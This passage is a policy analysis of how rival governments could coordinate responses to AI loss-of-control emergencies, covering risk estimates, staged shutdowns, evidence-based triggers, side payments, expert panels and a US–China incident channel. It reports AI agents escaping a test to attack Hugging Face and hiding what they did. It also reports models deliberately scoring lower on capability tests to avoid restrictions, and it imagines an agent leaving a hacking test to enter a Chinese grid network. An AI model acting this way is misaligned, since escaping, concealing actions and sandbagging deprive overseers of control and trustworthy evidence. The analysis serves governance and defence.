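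| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction in the coming decades | 10–20% | Antena 3 |
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Harvard audience, before the event (median) | Extinction or disempowerment, if AI develops unimpeded | 40–60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
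| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, no deadline | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams (reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | Klainerman |

The rows describe different events over different periods, so they can't be compared directly. They also differ from the model's *p*, which is the chance that one particular alarm is real. But someone who thinks AI systems will probably never escape control is likely to start with a low *p* for any report of an escape.

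The results also depend on who answered. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates the typical researcher's concern. Among those who answered the extinction question, a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median.

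Past accuracy does not show whom to believe. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks, including those from AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. A good record on questions that resolve within three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about an event that has never happened.

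Asking AI systems to settle the disagreement would not help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the researchers' survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title is well within the range of human answers, which is unsurprising because the models learned from human writing.

Opinions are much closer on smaller disasters. The 2026 survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, even though superforecasters supplied most of the sceptics in the older study. Members of the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks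 or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

Political leaders rarely give probabilities, but their public statements also vary. After Hinton addressed European Union leaders in Dublin on November 13, 2026, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "enormous risks" and "runaway AI", according to McCurry in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, had said on arrival that there were much more important things to discuss, meaning the choice of who would represent the Union in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. A leader whose country borders Russia could accept Hinton's estimate and still put Ukraine first that week. Some governments also know less about the subject than others, and RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* calls awareness of frontier AI "uneven" across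 Europe.

Six days later, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good". He said its bad elements needed careful management but opposed any "globalist regulation", Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. China's president, Xi Jinping, asked for closer coordination with the United States to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

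Trump and Xi may disagree more about the remedy than the danger, since both say AI needs to be handled with care. Their speeches are also poor evidence of what they privately believe, because an American president may not want to alarm investors in American AI companies, and a Chinese president may hope that joint rules will slow those companies down.

### The case for each view

People who fear extinction can make a strong case without claiming it is likely. If the possible loss in the model were $200,000 billion instead of $2,000 billion, the threshold would fall from 5% to 0.05%. Even Government B, with its initial estimate of 0.1%, would then act before seeing any logs. Semafor's columnist makes a similar argument from history, saying it would have been wise to listen to the physicists who thought a century ago that splitting the atom could produce a terrible weapon, though others called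 the idea "moonshine".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting the race to build superhuman AI, which it says would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. But an argument based on the size of the possible losses can justify drastic action in response to almost any alarm, and governments cannot shut down their economies whenever someone describes a possible global catastrophe.

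A government may instead believe that falling behind is the greater danger. Trump has warned that far-reaching international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, rejects the idea that Europe should give up the race to build the most advanced models. The best argument for this view is that restraint only works if rivals are restrained too, and a country without advanced AI may be unable to defend itself against those who have it. This is a serious objection to long-term limits on development, but a much weaker one to isolating infected servers for two days.

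Some forecasters in the 2026 survey accepted that AI is dangerous but expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. There is some precedent for this. Chatham House (2026) points out that the Chernobyl accident led to international norms on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks worldwide. On this view, a sceptical government is right to wait for strong evidence. However, the first such evidence might be a disaster too large to recover from.

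Others regard AI as a normal technology, powerful but comparable to earlier inventions, and think that general resilience is the best protection against it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts thought the most likely outcome was that AI would matter about as much as electricity. Electricity caused fires and deaths, and societies responded over decades with fuses, building codes and trained electricians, without needing a treaty to contain it.

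The practical case for resilience is even stronger, because measures such as offline records and spare generators for hospitals are no-regret actions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* adds that open-weight models have real benefits, because they spread innovation and keep power from concentrating, but that keeping those benefits requires resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, information and institutions. (It also takes loss of control seriously, so one can favour resilience without thinking AI is normal.)

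Those who think AI is a normal technology can also point out, as Klainerman does, that recent advances, though impressive, do not by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence".

But resilience takes years to build and will always have gaps. A hospital's generator also cannot stop an AI agent running on servers in another country. And in the nine months before the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters raised the probability that AI would prove more important than electricity, closer in importance to the invention of agriculture.

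New incidents may not bring these groups closer to agreement, because they may disagree about what the incidents show. In the model, both governments agreed that the logs were ten times more likely if the alarm was real. After the attack on Hugging Face, someone worried about loss of control could point to the agents' escape from their test, while someone who sees AI as a normal technology could reply that the company stopped them, as companies do with other hackers.

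## Can rivals agree on what to do without agreeing on the threat?

People who disagree about what the Hugging Face attack means can still agree on most of the repairs. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two readings of the attack. The milder is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found failures in network isolation, the handling of credentials such as passwords, monitoring and response, all of which people on both sides would fix.

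Rival governments that disagree about the threat can still look for emergency measures they all support. If there are none, they can make promises that depend on future evidence, pay the reluctant party, ask a third party to judge the evidence, or look for a plan that works tolerably well whoever is right.

### Start with what is cheap

In the example of the two governments with the same computer logs, A put the chance of a real emergency at 17% and B put it at 1%. B refused a $50 billion joint shutdown because its estimate was below the 5% threshold. But suppose a smaller step would cost each government $1 billion and avert a tenth of the $2,000 billion loss, or $200 billion. The threshold for that step is 1/200, or 0.5%, so B accepts it.

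The governments could divide the whole shutdown into steps like this:

| Step | Added cost to each government | Added loss averted for each | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from the suspect servers and copy their logs | $1 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% |
| Isolate the affected data centres | $9 billion | $300 billion | 3% |
| Shut down computing across the region | $40 billion | $500 billion | 8% |

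A wants to take all three steps at once, but B agrees only to block the traffic. The copied logs might contain the second piece of evidence that would raise B's estimate to about 9%, and B would then accept the rest.

A no-regret action is worth its cost even if the AI emergency never comes. Cheap steps don't always meet that standard. Before the logs appeared, B put the chance at 0.1%, too low to justify even the $1 billion. The stronger cyberdefences that players wanted in the games run by Smith and colleagues probably are no-regret actions, because they also keep out ordinary criminals.

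At the end of 1999, the United States and Russia worked together to guard against false warnings of a missile attack, which some people feared would occur if computers misread the year 2000. Russian officials insisted that their missile forces would be unaffected, but they still sent officers to a temporary centre in Colorado. There, Russians and Americans watched American early-warning data side by side, and the Russians had a direct line to Moscow. Russia could take part without sharing the American worry because sending a few officers required little effort.

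In June 2000, the two presidents agreed to follow this with a permanent centre in Moscow, but disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up, and it never opened. Rivals may agree on a step only because it requires little of them.

Dividing a response into steps can also leave the worried party with less protection. If B's estimate is 6%, B would accept the whole shutdown as a package, because the package's threshold is 5%. But if A offered the steps one at a time, B would stop before the regional shutdown, which averts half of the total. A should therefore be cautious about splitting a package that B might accept whole.

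### Promises that depend on evidence

Governments can agree on a conditional shutdown without settling their disagreement about the threat. A sceptical government may refuse to shut down anything today but promise to do so if a particular trigger occurs. It can sign easily because it expects the trigger to occur rarely or never, while the worried government signs because it expects the trigger to occur.

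Suppose the trigger requires two independent signs, each present in 80% of real emergencies and 8% of false alarms. Out of 10,000 alarms, B expects only about 70 to meet the trigger, while A expects about 190. If both signs appear, B's estimate of the chance that the emergency is real will rise to 9%, so B will want to keep its promise. A trigger that gives the sceptic reason to act is much safer than one that only relies on it to keep its word. However, 36% of real emergencies will never show both signs, so they will not meet the trigger.

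Users of the Colorado River planned for shortages without having to decide whether the drought they faced in 2007 would last. Under rules adopted that year, Arizona and Nevada take less water if the federal government forecasts that Lake Mead will begin the year below 1,075 feet. Mexico later agreed to share shortages too. The forecast first fell below that level in August 2021, and all three took cuts the following year. However, the US government could pressure the two states, and nobody has similar power over the US and Chinese governments.

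Promises can also release money early. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes food aid that starts when a forecast shows trouble, before harvests fail and families sell what they own. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that this early aid improves households' diets. An AI plan could similarly release fuel for hospital generators at the first credible warning.

AI offers few triggers as clear as the level of a lake. "A loss-of-control incident" would be too vague. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so a plan with that trigger would be activated daily. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say at what threshold the risk of a model undermining human control justifies compulsory measures. Even with an agreed threshold, it may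 be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it, because its abilities may combine in unexpected ways.

A very precise trigger can fail too. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds whose investors would lose money if a disease outbreak met certain conditions. The investors were in the sceptic's position, earning interest by betting that they would not have to pay. An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. They paid about $132.5 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic.

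Parties may also tamper with the measurement. Some AI developers restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but the UN panel points out that the developers define those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. The model may also distort the result. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A trigger based on test scores therefore needs a second source of evidence, such as records of what the model did in ordinary use.

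Finally, a party may refuse to honour its promise. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any participant start a process that would restore UN sanctions if Iran seriously broke the terms, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the result. Russia and China accepted this when they had better relations with the Europeans and the promise may have looked unlikely to matter. When Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, Russia and China declared the move invalid and said they would not be bound by it.

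Rivals could start with a modest promise to meet. On September 21, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A sceptic gives up very little by promising to attend, and would at least hear the evidence.

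### Paying the reluctant party

In the running example, A expects the full shutdown to cost it $50 billion and prevent $170 billion of losses, a net gain of about $120 billion. B expects the same cost but only $10 billion of prevented losses, a net loss of about $40 billion. If A pays B any sum between $40 billion and $120 billion, both expect to come out ahead. With a payment of $80 billion, each would expect to gain about $40 billion.

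The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, grew by helping poorer countries pay to comply. China and India stayed out at first because they had contributed little to the damage and the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the parties set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Payments have also worked between military rivals. From the early 1990s the United States paid to dismantle missiles in the former Soviet Union that Moscow had aimed at American cities.

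Paying a party to join rewards it for sounding unconcerned. If B privately agrees with A's 17%, it expects to gain $120 billion from joining without payment. If it instead claims its estimate is only 1% and collects $80 billion, it expects to gain $200 billion. B would also have a reason to delay any joint study that might undermine its public doubts.

Under one climate scheme, factories in China, India and elsewhere earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a common refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that factories had a reason to make extra refrigerant just for the waste. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

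A could discourage B from pretending to doubt the threat by asking for a refund if the emergency proves real. Suppose A pays B $45 billion and B promises to return $300 billion in that case. If B really believes the chance of an emergency is 1%, it expects the refund to cost $3 billion on average, and it still gains about $2 billion overall. If B privately believes the chance is 17%, it expects the refund to cost $51 billion on average, which is more than the payment, so it would do better to admit that it agrees and join for nothing. The deal also leaves A slightly better off than if B joined for free.

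The refund would be due just after a disaster, when B could least afford it, and B could avoid paying by denying that the emergency had been real. A neutral bank might hold the money, but hardly any government would tie up $300 billion in advance. The idea is more practical for small steps. For large ones, A could pay only documented costs, or lend B backup computers for its hospitals. If B were pretending, it would still gain something, but no more than its actual costs.

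### Letting someone else judge

If governments cannot agree on what the evidence means, they may accept the judgement of experts they chose together. Two international groups already assess the evidence on AI, and both have written about loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Its February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, concluded that current AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. AI agents still failed at long tasks, and attempts to disable oversight had appeared mainly in rudimentary forms in laboratories. The abilities that could lead to loss of control were improving, but there was too little evidence to say whether they eventually would.

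The UN panel sounded more worried in its preliminary report that July, saying there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions and growing evidence that they sometimes did not. The Hugging Face attack followed, and in September Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. But the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

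These conclusions are compatible, because an AI system can break out of a test without being able to escape people's control for long. But a sceptical government could quote the February report and a worried one the September brief, and both would be quoting Bengio. The two groups also share Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the panel and were senior advisers to the safety report, so agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no experts in common.

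Neither group requires its experts to agree with every sentence. The panel calls its preliminary report "a broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The safety report gives its writing team full discretion and says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government. Both reports describe scientific disputes, but a government deciding whether to shut down a data centre would find it much more useful to know how many experts rejected a finding and what odds each expert would give.

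Such figures might vary widely. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that, at the launch of the panel's September brief, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolation. Other members criticised the apocalyptic language of some people in the industry. This caution gives the panel a better chance of keeping sceptics' trust, although it may also frustrate governments that want to know what to do.

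Neither group has the full backing of both leading AI powers. The safety report's list of countries that nominated reviewers includes China but not the United States. Euronews (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The 40 members still include two Americans and two Chinese, who serve in a personal capacity.

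A party that dislikes the panel's findings can also attack its members' independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it had assessed. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. It would be hard to find 40 people who understand frontier AI and have no connection to the companies that make it, but a government looking for a reason to ignore the panel will not accept that as an excuse.

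Neither group could judge an incident while it was happening. The panel published its brief on Hugging Face two months after OpenAI admitted its role, which is quick for a scientific committee but too slow to help in an emergency. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* relied on the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, and did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel does not expect to publish its first comprehensive report until 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, so it might not be allowed to consider the first question in the fictional attack on the power plants, which is whether B's military is responsible.

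A smaller group of examiners could be on call, with access to logs that the companies had promised in advance. They should only estimate how much more likely the logs would be in a real emergency than in a false alarm. A and B agreed on this number in the example, but real governments would probably argue about it. The examiners could supply it without saying how dangerous AI is in general, and each government would then combine it with its own starting estimate.

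Even a narrow finding can lead a government to shut down the body that made it. In 2015 the UN Security Council, including Russia, unanimously created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack six months earlier. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November. Investigators of an AI incident would need a mandate that neither government could end because of a single finding.

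### Planning without a shared forecast

Most planning begins with a forecast, but rival governments and organisations cannot agree on one. Some methods for *deep uncertainty*, where people cannot agree on the odds or on how the system works, begin with the plan instead.

Researchers at RAND developed a method called *robust decision making*. The parties list the actions available, the things nobody controls and the results they care about. A computer then runs each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, including the ones each party considers likely. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. The parties change the plan to cope with those conditions, compare the trade-offs and test it again. A sceptic can accept that a plan would fail in a particular future without agreeing that this future is likely.

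The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River used the method in a study completed in 2012. People disagreed about whether the river's future flow would resemble the past century, the longer record in tree rings or the drier projections of climate models. The study tested the system against all of these. It found Lake Mead particularly vulnerable if the long-term flow fell below roughly 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than about 13 million. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land with water a foot deep.)

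The analysts also assembled packages of measures for people with different priorities. One favoured reliable supplies, another favoured the environment, and a third contained only the measures common to both. Rivals planning for an AI emergency would want something close to that third package. But the analysts did not decide who should give up water, and the states have quarrelled about that ever since.

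An AI version would have a weaker foundation, because hydrologists have measured rivers for a century and nobody has a reliable model of how a rogue agent would spread. Choosing which futures to consider can also mean taking a position on the threat without saying so. Suppose the parties pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's outcome and the best outcome they could have achieved. In the running example, a needless shutdown has a regret of $50 billion, but doing nothing in a real emergency has a regret of $950 billion. Under this rule, they would order a full shutdown after every alarm. The calculation would leave out B's doubts, and B would surely notice. It is better to show both governments where each plan fails and let them argue about the cost of fixing those failures.

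*Assumption-based planning*, which RAND developed for the US Army, needs no computer model. Planners list the assumptions in an existing plan and pick out those that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail. For each one, they choose a *signpost* that would warn of failure, a *shaping action* that makes failure less likely, and a *hedging action* in case the assumption fails anyway.

The plan for the fictional attack assumes, for example, that Company A's stop command works on Company B's servers. A failed trial of the command would be the signpost. The companies could test the command every three months as a shaping action and fit a physical switch to the servers as a hedge. They can agree to this even if they disagree completely about how often anyone will need the command. But the method only protects against assumptions somebody thinks to write down, so each side should make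 its own list before they compare them.

### False comfort and exposed weaknesses

One objection is that agreeing on easy steps makes leaders feel safer than they are. A minister who has signed an agreement with a rival may consider the matter closed, and officials may point to a new telephone line when asked why no data centre has an off switch. The permanent warning centre never opened, which suggests that easy cooperation doesn't automatically lead to anything larger.

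The objection is strongest when a cheap agreement replaces a better one that was within reach. It is weaker if B would have refused everything else, because the alternative was then no agreement. To guard against complacency, the parties could list in the agreement the emergencies it would not stop, and set a date to discuss the next step. A should also keep preparing on its own, because it can't infer from what B signs for $1 billion what B would do for $50 billion.

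The other objection is that planning with a rival reveals weaknesses. A list of the power stations that most need protection would also show the rival which ones to attack. Governments can avoid much of this risk by keeping such lists private, rehearsing with invented power stations, and sharing only what the other side needs, such as whom to call and what a warning should contain.

The trigger is harder to hide. If A's data centres will disconnect whenever certain logs appear, then anyone who can forge those logs can disconnect them. B would have little reason to do this under a joint plan, because its own data centres would shut down too, but a terrorist group would want to stop both. Requiring two signs from separate sources, one in each country, would make forgery harder but would also slow the response to a real escape, and the worried government would have to decide how much delay it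 could accept.

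## What have the United States and China agreed, and what is missing?

A trigger that needs evidence from two countries is useful only if each can tell the other what it has seen. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. By November 21, neither had published rules for using it.

### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

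The warning channel grew out of trade talks. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that economic officials met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the channel. The channel therefore has a senior sponsor who often sees his Chinese counterparts, but a dispute over tariffs or computer chips could stall the work on AI.

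As Xi's visit ended, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published Beijing's list of eight points in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts are nearly identical on AI. In both, the governments agree to a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November, and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

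The United States and China differ over what to call the technology. The American text refers to "SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

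The difference probably matters little now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. A future official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary agent did not count as superintelligence. The governments could prevent this by defining incidents by what happened rather than how intelligent the system was.

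Beijing's list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A working group on that subject met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI agent entered a military network, officials might therefore have two lines of communication and would need to give the same account on both.

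### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

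Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) expected them to discuss the details of the incident channel that day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel.

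Trump told journalists the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent described a separate agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These rules differ, since a drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account contains neither version. Leaders often discuss more than they publish, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing disagrees.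 But officials cannot base plans on a rule that only one side has described.

The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions import duties and a trade truce as topics for that meeting, but not the AI channel. The truce expires on January 10, so trade will probably take up much of the leaders' time.

### What the channel still has to settle

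A duty officer would find answers to very few of their questions in the public record. The rules suggested below are illustrations, not proposals from either government.

| Question | What is public | A rule that might work |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent spoke of "serious" ones | An AI agent enters a network in the other country without permission, whatever the damage |
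| Who answers at each end? | Nothing | A named office with staff on duty day and night |
| What is the deadline? | Bessent wants prompt warnings | A first notice within six hours of discovery, and a fuller one within three days |
| What data does the sender include? | Nothing | Times, addresses of the machines involved, and ways to recognise the agent |
| How can the receiver check the warning? | Nothing | Records that a third party has held since before the incident |
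| Do companies take part? | Nothing | The developer's engineers join a technical call with officials from both governments |

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The answer affects who should be on duty, because investigators handle thefts, network specialists handle intrusions and financial regulators handle crashes. The governments should name an office rather than a person as the contact, because officials can be replaced. Trump recently replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technical outages, and a warning sent to the old director might have waited for days.

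EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes Bessent's idea that each side could warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Read strictly, this would not help a country that is under attack and does not know whose model is responsible. Hugging Face faced the same problem in July. Both sides should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings.

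The governments may have agreed on more in private, and they have good reason to keep contact details and message formats secret. But they cannot keep the threshold entirely secret, because engineers at AI companies need to know what to report.

### What earlier channels show

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following year. It carried typed text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and gave translators exact wording to work from. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock, so each side knew the line worked.

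The hotline was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking his claim. A government could not check a rival's claim about an AI incident this way, because the evidence is on a company's computers.

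The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships had collided while harassing each other, and their crews sometimes aimed guns or missile launchers at the other side in mock attacks. The two navies agreed to stop these practices and use standard signals, and their officers met every year to review incidents. They could do this without agreeing about the Cold War because the rules covered acts that a captain could see, such as a gun aimed at his ship. The agreement did not end deliberate provocation, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But it gave both navies regular practice at discussing an incident before it became a crisis.

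Since 1988, nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow have exchanged routine notices in agreed formats, for example about missile tests. Staff who handle ordinary messages every week are more likely to understand an urgent one. In 2013, the two governments decided to use the centres for cyber incidents too. American officials used this link in late October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. Moscow received the warning but went on denying the interference.

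Channels between Washington and Beijing have a weaker record, mainly because political disputes have interrupted them. The two militaries signed an agreement in 1998 to hold talks on maritime safety. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest round took place in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

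In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China's defence ministry refused the call, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Beijing maintained that the balloon was a civilian airship, so taking the call might have looked like accepting its destruction. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines themselves, comparing them to seat belts that encourage reckless driving. An AI company might likewise take more risks with its tests if a phone call could ease tensions after an accident.

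The refusal suggests that answering an AI warning should be a routine task for a duty officer rather than a favour between ministers. If an office had to acknowledge every notice within an hour, its staff could reply without accepting the sender's explanation. A government could still order them not to reply, but that would breach an agreed procedure, which declining the invitation in 2023 did not.

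### An American agent in a Chinese network

Suppose an American company is testing how well its AI agents can hack. The agents leave the test environment and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company, where they copy maintenance files. Ten hours later, the American company notices and suspends the model. It tells the US government 14 hours after the intrusion, much faster than some companies did in 2026. American officials now have to decide what to send to Beijing.

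| What Beijing would want to know | What it would do with the answer | Why Washington might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Which company and model were involved, and what the test was for | Judge whether the explanation is plausible | Beijing would learn what an unreleased model can do |
| When the agents acted, and from which machines | Find them in the electricity company's records | American agencies may use the same cloud providers |
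| Which weakness let the agents in | Close it | American spies may be using the same weakness |
| What the agents copied, and who has it now | Assess the damage | American intelligence may want to read the files |
| Whether any agents are still running | Decide whether to disconnect equipment | The company may not be sure |

The third row is probably the hardest for Washington. Leaving the weakness out of the message keeps the Chinese network open to any surviving agent, but including it may end American intelligence's access to other Chinese networks with the same flaw.

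Even a complete message might not persuade Beijing, because a government whose spies had broken into an electricity company would also want to blame a runaway test. Both governments have treated talk of dangerous AI as a trick. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, Trump called fears about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused an American AI executive of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

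Beijing needs evidence that Washington would be much more likely to provide after an accident than after a spying operation. Detailed records would not be enough. If Washington listed every file the agents opened, and the list matched China's own records, Beijing would learn that Washington knows what happened. It still could not rule out that someone ordered it, because the organisers of a spying operation would have the same list.

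Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that an intrusion was an accident and an 80% chance that it was a spying operation. They think Washington would claim an accident after 90% of real accidents, but also after 60% of operations, because making the excuse has no downside. Out of 100 intrusions, they would expect the claim after 18 accidents and 48 operations. Hearing the claim would raise their estimate of an accident from 20% to only about 27% (18 of 66).

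Now suppose that Washington also reveals the weakness and lets an outside examiner see the test records. This second message is far more credible than the first because a spying agency that sent it would lose its access and risk exposure. The officials think Washington would send it after 60% of accidents but only 5% of operations. They would therefore expect it after 12 accidents and 4 operations, so their estimate of the chance of an accident rises to 75% (12 of 16).

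A warning is also more convincing if it arrives before Chinese engineers have noticed anything, rather than after Beijing has complained, because a spy has little reason to report an undiscovered break-in. Records of the same agents attacking targets in the United States and elsewhere during the same test would help too.

Beijing could still suspect that someone had written the records afterwards. To guard against this, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of its test records every hour and deposit it with a body that both governments trust. A fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the records but changes if anyone alters them, so an examiner could later check the records against the deposited codes. This would rule out a story invented after the event, but it would not expose an operation disguised as a test from the start.

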